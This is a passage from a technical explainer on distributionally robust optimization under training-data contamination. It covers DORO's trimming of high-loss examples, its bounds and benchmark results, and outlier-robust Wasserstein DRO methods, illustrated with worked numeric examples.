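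Trimming one example removes the mislabeled one. Nine remain, each with an original weight of 1/9, and the cap allows up to five times that, or 0.556. The adversary puts this much weight on the rare example and spreads the other 0.444 over the easy ones, so the objective is $0.556 \times 1.0 + 0.444 \times 0.2 = 0.644$. Trimming two examples also removes the rare one, which leaves only the easy examples and an objective of 0.2.

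The same trimming affects the other objectives as follows. The table gives the weight of the rare example.

| Objective | No trimming | Trim one | Trim two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |
| KL, $\tau = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 2$ | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 8$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Trimming one example helps the rare example most where the mislabeled example had been taking weight from it. But the uncertainty set stays as wide as before. With chi-squared at $\rho = 8$, trimming moves all of the adversary's weight from one mislabeled example to one correctly labeled example, which is still over-pessimistic for training on nine examples.

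### Training one batch at a time

For a neural network, Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to each batch of $n$ examples:

1. Compute the $n$ losses and sort them.
2. Set aside the $\lfloor \varepsilon n \rfloor$ highest.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimizes the dual objective on the rest, using a one-dimensional numerical search.
4. Hold $\eta$ fixed and take one gradient step on $\theta$.

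DORO does not permanently discard any data, since an example it sets aside in one epoch can return in the next. It also needs no retraining and works on streaming data, unlike the repeated removal of examples that Zhai and colleagues used on COMPAS.

The number of outliers varies from batch to batch, though. With a batch of 400 and 0.5% outliers, DORO sets aside two images from each batch. About 13% of batches contain no outliers, so two valid images are lost, while about 32% contain more than two, so some outliers remain in training. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) object that DORO assumes too strong an adversary, one that can corrupt a share of the data at will, and that this wastes data in practice.

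An example trimmed by mistake can also keep being trimmed. CVaR trains more on examples with high losses, which tends to lower those losses, but DORO doesn't train on the examples with the highest losses. If crane chicks are among those examples early on, their losses will probably be near the top again in the next epoch, unless training on other birds also improves the network's predictions for chicks.

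The same property is an advantage when the trimmed example is mislabeled. Zhai extended the earlier result on linear models with linearly independent inputs to the logistic loss. The extension assumes that every weight stays above some positive value, the training loss goes to zero, and the direction of the parameters converges. Under these conditions, the weights again do not affect that direction, and the model fits every label, including the wrong ones. The result does not apply to DORO because DORO sets some weights to zero, and a mislabeled example that stays trimmed no longer affects the solution.

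### Bounds on the damage

Zhai and colleagues measure success by the DRO risk on the clean distribution $P$, which the learner never sees. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the DORO objective on $P_{\text{train}}$, with $\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_0$. They assume that the loss is nonnegative and that its tail on clean data is limited, in the sense that $\sigma_{2k} = (\mathbb E_P[\ell^{2k}])^{1/2k}$ is finite at $\hat\theta$. A larger $k$ means a lighter tail, and $\sigma_2$ is the root-mean-square loss. For CVaR the proof gives

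$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta; P) - \inf_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P) \;\le\; \frac{2k}{2k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{2k}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{2k}}.$$

First, the candidate $P'$ that DORO selects and the true $P$ both come from removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the same distribution, so they differ in at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of their mass. In the ten examples, two sets of nine differ by at most one example in nine. Second, a difference of that size can change CVaR by only a limited amount, because the clean loss rarely takes very high values. The proof splits the losses at some height, bounds the part below it by the height times the differing mass and the part above it by the tail assumption, and picks the height that minimizes the sum. Third, since $P$ is one of the candidates, the DORO risk of any $\theta$ is no higher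 than its clean DRO risk. Minimizing the DORO risk therefore comes close to minimizing the clean DRO risk.

For chi-squared DRO, the excess is at most a constant times $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{\frac12 - \frac{1}{2k}}$, for $k$ above 1. When the tail is very light, reducing the share of outliers $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 reduces the CVaR bound by a factor of about 100, but the chi-squared bound by a factor of only about 10. Trimming therefore doesn't remove the square root that made chi-squared weights so sensitive to a few outliers.

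Another theorem concerns groups. If $\sigma_2$ is at most $\sigma$ for every $\theta$, then the mean loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ is at most

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta; P_{\text{train}}),\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where the first term is three times the DORO risk. The second term is a floor that training can't lower, and it is often high. A group with share $\alpha$ can't have a mean loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ in any case, or the root-mean-square loss of the whole population would exceed $\sigma$. The floor lies below that trivial limit only if $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is less than $\alpha/9$. To learn anything from the theorem about a group that makes up 20% of the data, the user needs $\varepsilon$ below about 2.2%.

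These results apply to the exact minimizer on the full distribution, without sampling error. They don't cover the batch algorithm or show that gradient descent finds the minimizer. Even if the loss is convex, the DORO objective generally isn't, because it is the minimum of many convex functions, one for each way of trimming. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding its minimizer is generally difficult for neural networks. For their algorithm, they borrow from an earlier trimming method that has been proven to converge for a few simple problems.

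### Outliers that look like a minority

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed chi-squared DRO to protect groups that the learner can't identify. They warned that their method conflicts with classical robust statistics, because high-loss points planted by an adversary "can easily resemble a minority group". They left open whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer to that question.

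Suppose two of the losses in the ten examples are swapped, so that the rare example has a loss of 4.0 and the mislabeled one has a loss of 1.0. This could happen if the mislabeled egret looks like a crane and the rare chick looks like neither. Trimming one example now removes the chick, and CVaR gives the mislabeled egret a weight of 0.56. The algorithm cannot distinguish this case from the original one because it makes the same calculation on the same ten losses.

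Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 crowdworkers to rate them. In a simulation based on these ratings, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Participants' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, but a trimming rule might well remove the tweets with the most unusual slang first. If dissatisfied users leave, as in the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, the group shrinks and a fixed trimmed fraction can more easily cover all of it.

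DORO's theorems don't resolve this ambiguity. The proof that no learner can improve on the rates depends on it. Take two models and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the photographs and 10 on the other 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.25 on every photograph. The training losses fit two stories:

- The 1% are crane chicks with correct labels. At $\alpha = 0.2$, A's clean CVaR is $0.01 \times 10/0.2 = 0.5$, so B is better by 0.25.
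- The 1% are mislabeled egrets. On clean data A's loss is 0, so A is better by 0.25.

A learner that has only these data must choose the same model in either story, so it chooses wrongly in one of them. DORO trims the 1%, computes a risk of 0 for A and picks A whichever story is true.

The bound holds in both cases because of the assumption about the tail. A valid group with share $\varepsilon$ can have a mean loss of at most $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{-1/2k}$, so it contributes at most $\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/2k}/\alpha$ to CVaR, which matches DORO's error rate up to constants. The theorem limits the error from wrongly deleting valid examples, without assuming that the deleted examples are outliers.

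This still partly answers Hashimoto and colleagues. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, trimming can remove only a small part of any group that CVaR was supposed to protect. A group smaller than $\varepsilon$ may be removed entirely, but a group that small has no guarantee under CVaR at that $\alpha$ anyway.

### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds each have 16 overlapping groups. The table gives mean test accuracies in percent with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments-Wilds.

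| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | ERM | 69.31 ± 0.19 | 68.83 ± 0.18 |
| | CVaR | 68.52 ± 0.31 | 68.22 ± 0.30 |
| | CVaR-DORO | 69.38 ± 0.10 | 69.11 ± 0.05 |
| | Chi-squared DRO | 67.93 ± 0.40 | 67.32 ± 0.60 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 69.62 ± 0.16 | 69.22 ± 0.11 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.01 ± 0.38 | 53.94 ± 2.02 |
| | CVaR | 82.83 ± 1.33 | 66.44 ± 2.34 |
| | CVaR-DORO | 92.91 ± 0.48 | 72.17 ± 3.14 |
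| | Chi-squared DRO | 83.85 ± 1.42 | 67.76 ± 3.22 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 82.18 ± 1.17 | 68.33 ± 1.79 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 92.04 ± 0.24 | 64.62 ± 2.48 |
| | CVaR | 89.11 ± 0.76 | 63.90 ± 4.42 |
| | CVaR-DORO | 90.45 ± 0.70 | 68.00 ± 2.10 |
| | Chi-squared DRO | 90.08 ± 0.92 | 65.55 ± 1.51 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 90.11 ± 1.09 | 67.19 ± 2.51 |

DORO's clearest gain was on CelebA, where CVaR-DORO beat plain CVaR by almost 6 points on the worst group and 10 on average. On COMPAS, DORO raised both DRO methods from below ERM to slightly above it. On CivilComments, the intervals for the DORO methods all overlapped those of the matching DRO methods. Chi-squared DORO on CelebA gained only half a point on the worst group and lost 1.7 points on average, an exception to Zhai and colleagues' claim that DORO improves both accuracies on all three datasets. DORO also had one more setting to tune,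 which gives it some advantage when best results are compared.

Trimming made training steadier. On CelebA with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it reduced the standard deviation of average test accuracy between epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-squared DRO, compared with 0.7 for ERM. Worst-group accuracy remained erratic, although its standard deviation fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for chi-squared DRO, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

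The accuracies in the previous table all come from checkpoints chosen with group labels. Zhai and colleagues also tried three selection rules that don't need group labels. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA under each rule. All the DRO and DORO methods use $\alpha = 0.2$, and DORO also uses $\varepsilon = 0.005$.

| Method | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
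|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

DORO trains without group labels, but its good results depended on having them for validation. When models are selected without them, CVaR-DORO's 18-point advantage over ERM disappears. Zhai and colleagues connect this to the first theorem of Hu and colleagues. If we know only which validation examples each model gets wrong, no selection rule is provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy.

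### Choosing the trimmed fraction

On CelebA with $\alpha = 0.2$, worst-group accuracy rose with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.005 and then fell for both DORO methods. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the real noise level is also about 0.005. The smallest group, men with blond hair, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

Outliers with the highest losses receive a share $\varepsilon_0/\alpha$ of CVaR's weight. If the conjecture is right and $\alpha$ matches the smallest group, that share is $0.005/0.0085$, or 59%. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 2.5%.

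The second figure is hard to reconcile with the results. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR reached 49.9% on the worst group and CVaR-DORO reached 72.2%, though the only difference was that CVaR-DORO left out two images in each batch of 400. These images have more influence than their weights suggest, because a network that is right about 95% of the time has small gradients on most of the other images in the fifth with the highest losses. It is unclear whether this can explain a 22-point difference.

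Trimming also did not make a small $\alpha$ usable. The best $\alpha$ for CVaR rose from 0.1 without trimming to 0.2 with it, and in a separate test at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ both DORO methods did best at $\alpha = 0.25$. Trimming should have lowered the best $\alpha$ if outliers were the only reason that CVaR needs an $\alpha$ far above the smallest group's share. So either much of the contamination survives the trimming, or a small $\alpha$ is over-pessimistic even on fairly clean data.

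The peak at 0.005 is weak evidence about the noise level, since it marks the point where the benefit of removing outliers stops outweighing the loss of useful images. On COMPAS the best $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, which doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of the records are corrupt. Trimming correctly labeled records of defendants with unexpected outcomes could also stabilize training.

Trimming too little can be as harmful as trimming too much. In the earlier Waterbirds case, with 1% wrong labels and $\alpha = 0.0117$, the mislabeled examples received about 85% of CVaR's weight. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 removes half of them, but the rest still receive 43%. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.015 removes them all, along with valid examples that make up 0.5% of the data. If the next-highest losses belong to waterbirds on land, this removes about 24 of the 56.

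On CelebA, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 corresponds to 814 images, enough to cover 59% of the blond men. The group theorem would be informative for them only with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.001. Chi-squared DORO had its best result at 0.01, which is a larger share of the data than the whole group. On CivilComments, DORO set aside one comment in each batch of 128, or about 2,100 per epoch, while the smallest group has 1,003. Worst-group accuracy did not fall in these cases, which suggests that the trimmed examples were not mainly from the worst group. Zhai and colleagues don't report which examples were trimmed. Counting the blond men among the trimmed images, and having people check the labels, would be a more direct test.

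### Cutting, tilting and capping

The average of ranked range loss sorts the $n$ losses, skips the $m$ highest and averages the next $k - m$. If $m = \varepsilon n$ and $k - m = \alpha(n - m)$ are whole numbers, it equals CVaR-DORO on the whole dataset. In the ten examples, $m = 1$ and $k = 3$ give $(1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$, close to DORO's 0.644, which averages over 1.8 examples instead of two. The total of the averaged losses is the sum of the $k$ highest losses minus the sum of the $m$ highest. If the loss is convex, both sums are convex, so methods for minimizing a difference of convex functions apply. As with DORO, the skipped losses may come from outliers or from rare examples.

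Negative exponential tilting gradually reduces the weight of high-loss examples instead of removing them. It uses the KL weights with the sign of the temperature reversed, so each example's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$. Kumar and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2021) with showing that this protects a model against corrupted training data. They group it with min-min DRO, the optimistic objective of robust statistics.

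At $\tau = 1$, the mislabeled example's weight among the ten falls from 0.10 to 0.003, and the rare example's falls from 0.10 to 0.053. For the logistic loss, $e^{-\ell}$ is the model's probability $p$ for the recorded label, and the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $1 - p$. Their product, $p(1-p)$, is the gradient magnitude of the model's probability of error, $1 - p$. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when the model assigns the recorded label a very low probability. The mislabeled example's share of the total gradient magnitude drops from 32% to about 1%, and the rare example's from 21% to 16%. Tilting therefore gives the rare example less influence than ERM does, but reduces it much less than trimming two examples would. It provides robustness to outliers but no protection against distribution shift. A two-level version can handle both, but it requires the groups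 to be known, as Kumar and colleagues note.

Kumar and colleagues' method keeps the positive tilt of KL DRO but caps the weights so that no example can dominate a batch. It is meant for noisy data rather than a malicious adversary. Suppose we cap the losses at 1.0 before computing the KL weights at $\tau = 1$. The mislabeled example's weight falls from 0.81 to 0.18, and the rare example's rises from 0.04 to 0.18. The mislabeled example still gets more weight than under ERM, but the rare example can't be deleted by mistake. Kumar and colleagues report that the method improved BERT, a language model, by 1.94% on the GLUE benchmark and raised worst-case accuracy in few-example image classification by up to 3%.

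A more recent test, in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025), uses a Bayesian variant that draws many plausible data distributions from a posterior instead of relying on a single worst case. It computes the expected loss under each distribution, applies a convex function that gives high values more weight, and averages the results. Each draw is in effect a random reweighting of the data, so draws that happen to emphasize outliers get more influence.

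Bariletto and colleagues simulated a linear regression with 90 features and 100 observations, replacing 5% of the observations with draws from a very different distribution. The training loss settled, but error on new data grew and became erratic, until the method did worse than ordinary least squares. They then added DORO's step, which filters out the worst-fitting share of observations at each update. Error on new data became stable and lower than that of least squares, and the improvement held on average over 200 simulations. This setting was favorable for trimming because the outliers came from a clearly different distribution and the data contained no rare but valid group.

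Their convergence theorem also leaves the outlier-or-minority question open. It bounds the excess risk by a term that vanishes with more data plus a multiple of

$$\sup_\theta \left| \inf_{P'} \mathbb E_{P'}[\ell] - \mathbb E_{P}[\ell] \right|,$$

where $P'$ ranges over the ways of trimming the sample. With plenty of data, this quantity is near zero only if trimming leaves the average clean loss unchanged for every $\theta$. That requires the outliers to have losses at least as high as all the clean examples, under good models and bad ones alike, and it requires $\varepsilon$ to match their share. On clean data with any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the condition fails as soon as one model in the class fits some examples better than others, because trimming then lowers the average.

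## Wasserstein robustness with contaminated training data

DORO identifies outliers by their losses, which suits an adversary that reweights examples. A Wasserstein adversary moves examples, so an outlier can also do damage by being far from the other data.

### How one distant point widens the ball

Wasserstein DRO protects only against distributions within a ball around the training data, so this ball should contain the clean distribution. Suppose the clean data all lie at one point, and an error moves a share $\varepsilon$ of them a distance $D$ away. Undoing the error means moving mass $\varepsilon$ over distance $D$, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the clean and contaminated distributions is $\varepsilon D$. The radius must be at least this large, and since $D$ has no upper limit, the required radius can be arbitrarily large even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

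In the temperature example, 1% of the readings are 19,980 degrees too high, so the radius has to be at least 199.8. A ball that wide also lets the adversary shift all hundred readings by 199.8 degrees. With the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared movement, the radius would have to be $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,D = 1{,}998$. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) points out that, in general, an adversary who chooses where the outliers go can make the distance arbitrarily large.

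For a linear classifier with logistic loss and no intercept, a radius of $\varepsilon D$ adds a penalty of $\varepsilon D\|\theta\|$ to the ordinary loss. At $\theta = 0$, the gradient for each example has half the norm of its input. If every clean input has norm at most $R$, the average gradient therefore has norm at most $(R + \varepsilon D)/2$. When $\varepsilon D$ exceeds $R$, the penalty increases faster than the loss can decrease in any direction, so the objective is minimized at $\theta = 0$. For example, if $R = 10$ and 1% of the inputs are displaced by more than 1,000 units, the classifier assigns both labels a probability of one half for every input.

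Outliers in the training data lead to over-pessimism when the engineer widens the Wasserstein ball only to include the clean distribution. A small radius avoids the heavy penalty that comes with a large one, but the ball then excludes the clean distribution, and the outliers still count in full in the average loss.

### Relocating a fraction of the mass for free

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change how the ball measures distance. Before comparing two distributions, they let up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass of one of them go anywhere free of charge:

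$$W_p^\varepsilon(P_1, P_2) = \inf_{P' :\, \mathrm{TV}(P', P_1) \le \varepsilon} W_p(P', P_2).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, relocating the reading of 20,000 does not count toward the distance, so the distance from the contaminated temperatures to the clean ones falls from 199.8 to zero.

In their model, the clean distribution first undergoes a Wasserstein perturbation of at most $\rho$, and then an adversary corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the result. The learner minimizes the worst-case loss over the distributions that could have been the clean one:

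$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal G,\; W_p^\varepsilon(P_{\text{train}}, Q) \le \rho} \; \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

The class $\mathcal G$ expresses the assumptions about clean data. Nietert and colleagues mostly take it to be the distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. Like the assumptions about clean data in Chan and colleagues' work, this limit excludes distributions with arbitrarily distant readings from the set. If the standard deviation is at most 1, a group of 1% of the readings can lie at most about 10 degrees from the rest. The reading of 20,000 can't keep its 1% weight either, because it alone would produce a standard deviation of almost 2,000. At $\rho = 0$, every distribution left in the set has a mean between about 19.9 and 20.1.

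### A risk bound with two parts

Let $L_\star$ be the most that the best model's loss can change per unit of movement in the data. For $p = 1$, Nietert and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the chosen model on the clean distribution is at most

$$L_\star \left( \frac{2\rho}{1-\varepsilon} + 2\,\tau(\mathcal G, 2\varepsilon) \right).$$

The first part accounts for small movements and the second for outliers. The quantity $\tau(\mathcal G, 2\varepsilon)$ is the farthest that a distribution in $\mathcal G$ can move, in Wasserstein distance, when someone deletes a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of its mass and rescales the rest.

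The clean distribution is in the set, so the chosen model's clean loss is at most its worst-case loss. That worst-case loss is at most the best model's, because the learner chose the model that minimizes worst-case loss. The remaining step is to show that the best model's loss is similar across the set. Any two distributions in the set are within $2\rho$ of each other, not counting the movement of a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the mass, and since both belong to $\mathcal G$, that fraction can't have moved very far.

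Under the variance limit, the outlier term is of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, 1% of the mass at a distance of 10 contributes $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1 = \sqrt{0.01}$. In $d$ dimensions the total variance can be $d$, so a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass can lie $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ away and contribute $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. With 100 dimensions and 1% outliers, the contribution is 1.0 instead of 0.1. The dependence on $d$ is unavoidable in general, because Nietert and colleagues construct multi-output regression problems on which every method has an error of at least this order. If the clean data have light, normal-like tails, the outlier term shrinks to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d + \log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or about 0.10 for 100 dimensions and 1% outliers.

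Many models use far fewer than $d$ dimensions of the data. If the best model's loss depends on the data only through $k$ linear features, $k$ replaces $d$ and the outlier term becomes $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$. Linear regression with one output has $k = 1$, because its loss depends only on $\theta^\top x - y$.

The radius also has to cover sampling error, which makes it depend on the dimension again. In the cases Nietert and colleagues treat, the distance between a distribution and a clean sample of size $n$ is of order $\sqrt{d}\,n^{-1/d}$. Ignoring constants, reducing this distance to 0.1 in ten dimensions takes $10^{15}$ examples. They show that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ can be enough under stronger conditions on the data and the losses, but those conditions are hard to verify.

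### A dual that drops the lowest adjusted losses

The limit on the variance in every direction defines a non-convex set. To get a problem that a computer can solve, Nietert and colleagues first estimate a rough center $z_0$ with a trimmed mean of each coordinate. They then require the average squared distance from $z_0$ to be at most $\sigma^2$. They also let the adversary only delete a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data before moving the rest. Writing $z$ for an example $(x, y)$ and taking $p = 1$, the worst-case loss then equals

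$$\min_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0} \; \lambda_1\sigma^2 + \lambda_2\rho + \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[ \sup_z \; \ell(\theta; z) - \lambda_1\|z - z_0\|^2 - \lambda_2\|z - z_i\| \Big].$$

The adjusted loss of each training example $z_i$ is the highest loss it could reach by moving, after subtracting a penalty weighted by $\lambda_2$ for the movement and a penalty weighted by $\lambda_1$ for ending up far from the center. CVaR at $\alpha = 1 - \varepsilon$ averages the adjusted losses that remain after dropping the lowest fraction $\varepsilon$.

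Dropping the lowest adjusted losses can remove outliers, even though their original losses are high, because the penalty on distance from $z_0$ makes their adjusted losses low. Suppose the temperature estimate is 20, the loss is the absolute error, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 10$ and $z_0 = 20$. A reading of 20 has an adjusted loss of zero. For a reading of 20,000, the adjusted loss is maximized by moving the reading to 25.5 degrees, but is still only about $-199{,}770$, so CVaR drops the reading. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, the reading would stay at 20,000 and have an adjusted loss of 19,980, so CVaR would keep it.

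The method identifies outliers mainly by their distance from the center of the data. A damaged image file may be far from every bird photograph, and a brown, downy crane chick might be too. An egret mislabeled "crane" probably is not, because its features are those of an ordinary egret. The method can therefore discount the correctly labeled chick and keep the mislabeled egret, although the variance limit allows a small group of examples to be some distance away.

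If the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions that are concave in the data, as the absolute error is, the problem becomes a finite convex program. Nietert and colleagues tested it on ten-dimensional linear regression with 10 to 100 examples. They corrupted 10% of the examples by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the outputs by $-64$, and shifted every output by 0.1. Their method had low excess risk when they set the assumed share of outliers to the true share or to twice that. They chose this corruption because the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as the outliers become more extreme. They measured risk on the clean version of the training set rather than on new data. The experiment therefore confirms the theory in a favorable case but gives little evidence about how the method performs on typical data.

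A user who doesn't know $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ or $\sigma$ can use upper limits for all three, but the resulting bound is looser. Matching the bound for known parameters requires knowing $\rho$ (the size of the small movements) and either $\varepsilon$ or $\sigma$, each up to a constant factor.

### A price for reweighting instead of a fixed fraction

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace the fixed fraction with a price. Ordinary optimal transport has to account for every bit of mass in both distributions. Unbalanced transport allows a mismatch and charges for it. According to *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020), a transport measure of this kind gives outliers low weights. Wang and colleagues keep the total mass at 1 and charge only for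 reweighting the training examples:

$$UW(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \inf_{\bar P} \; \big\{ W_1(Q, \bar P) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P) \big\}.$$

The path from the training data $\hat P$ to $Q$ first reweights the examples, with a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence, and then moves them. Removing a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers incurs a penalty of $\beta \log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$, wherever they are. For the temperature readings with $\beta = 6$, this penalty is 0.06, compared with 199.8 for transport alone.

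A cheap way to remove outliers is also a cheap way to add weight to them. The ball around $\hat P$ still contains distributions that emphasize the outliers, as in KL-based DRO. Wang and colleagues therefore add prior knowledge in the form of a function $h$ that is large at suspected outliers, and subtract it from the loss. They also fix the price $\lambda$ of distance in advance instead of fixing a radius. The objective then becomes

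$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_i \exp\!\left( \frac{\sup_z \{\ell(\theta; z) - h(z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i)\}}{\lambda\beta} \right),$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving an example. When $\lambda$ is large, examples hardly move, and each one's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\exp\big((\ell_i - h_i)/(\lambda\beta)\big)$. These are the KL weights at temperature $\lambda\beta$, multiplied by a discount for suspicion.

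In the example with ten losses from the derivations, the weights depend heavily on $h$. At a temperature of 1 with no prior knowledge, the mislabeled example has a weight of 0.81 and the rare one 0.04. If $h$ is 5 for the mislabeled example and zero for the others, the weights are 0.03 and 0.21. If $h$ is 5 for both, the rare example's weight falls to 0.002. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, the method can do worse than ordinary DRO. In their experiments, $h$ is a multiple of the distance from an estimated center, or of its square, so it too may fail to distinguish a rare valid example from an outlier.

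They compared their method with standard DRO and the method of Nietert and colleagues on simulated data. In the classification test, 10% of 100 examples had their inputs multiplied by $-C$, so a larger $C$ puts the outliers farther away. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| $C$ | Standard DRO | Free relocation (Nietert) | Priced reweighting (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73 | 72 | 92 |
| 10 | 66 | 79 | 93 |
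| 30 | 68 | 90 | 96 |
| 100 | 56 | 97 | 95 |

Free relocation worked well only when the outliers were far away. Wang and colleagues explain that its CVaR step can exclude outliers only if they are clearly separated from the other data. Their method uses gradual weights and was accurate throughout, though at $C = 100$ its excess risk was slightly higher than that of free relocation (0.240 compared with 0.191).

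They also report that priced reweighting is much faster. On a regression problem with 10,000 examples, both methods reached an excess risk of 0.033, but free relocation took about 24 minutes and priced reweighting took 12 seconds. With 20,000 examples, free relocation had not finished after 200 minutes. The convex program for free relocation gains constraints with every example, whereas priced reweighting can use stochastic gradient steps.

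The regression test provides little evidence about protection against movement. Wang and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is large enough, it is optimal to leave every example in place, and the objective reduces to a weighted sum over the original data. With their settings of $\lambda = 10$ and a multiplier of 5 on the distance in $h$, this happens whenever the vector $(\theta, -1)$ has a length of at most 5. The low excess risk at such parameters comes from giving distant points less weight. All the test data were also normally distributed around a single center, which makes distance an unusually good sign of contamination.

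### Two sanity checks

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, propose two checks for any method meant to handle both outliers and distribution shift. The method should reduce to standard outlier-robust learning when the shift shrinks to zero, and to standard DRO when there are no outliers.

They argue that free relocation fails the first check. At $\rho = 0$, they show, its worst-case loss is

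$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}[\ell] + \varepsilon \sup_z \ell(\theta; z).$$

For the ten losses with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the CVaR term drops one of the easy examples and keeps the mislabeled one. The last term adds a tenth of the highest loss possible anywhere. Li and colleagues also show that for mean estimation with squared error, the objective is infinite for every estimate if $p < 2$. Third, they object that the risk bound depends on the dimension of the data or its features.

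The first two objections leave out the class $\mathcal G$. Nietert and colleagues include $\mathcal G$ in the definition and describe moment assumptions as necessary for meaningful guarantees, whereas Li and colleagues regard moment limits as a computational aid outside the original definition. With the variance limit, the mean-estimation objective is finite and the temperature estimate stays close to 20. For their computable version, Li and colleagues obtain the CVaR limit by letting $\sigma$ go to infinity. They consider this reasonable when the user knows little about the covariance, but their guarantee also assumes a bounded covariance.

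The objection about dimension is partly right. For the linear models that Li and colleagues study, the loss depends on one or two features of the data, so the outlier term is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under either approach. But the general sampling guarantee for free relocation still requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

Even with no outliers, $\mathcal G$ excludes any shifted distribution that is too spread out. Free relocation therefore matches standard Wasserstein DRO, as the second check requires, only when $\sigma$ is infinite, and then it fails the first check. This reflects a difference in purpose. Nietert and colleagues judge a model on the clean distribution, and both $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ describe damage to the training data. Li and colleagues judge it on a distribution that has shifted away from the clean one, and use $\rho$ only for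 that later shift. They consider both free relocation and priced reweighting better suited to outliers in the test data, and add that priced reweighting has no explicit bound on its estimation error.

### Reducing the shift to a penalty

Li and colleagues follow Blanchet and colleagues' order of events and place the Wasserstein-1 ball around the clean distribution $P$, which the learner never sees. The radius then doesn't have to grow with how far away the outliers are, because the ball no longer has to extend from the contaminated distribution to $P$.

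To make this usable, they consider generalized linear models, whose loss depends on the input only through the score $\theta^\top x$. The loss must be convex in the score and change by at most $L$ per unit of score. If labels stay fixed while inputs move, an earlier result on Wasserstein DRO gives

$$\sup_{Q :\, W_1(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb E_Q[\ell] = \mathbb E_P[\ell] + \rho L \|\theta\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the one that measures movement. (If movement is Euclidean, so is the penalty.) This covers the absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss.

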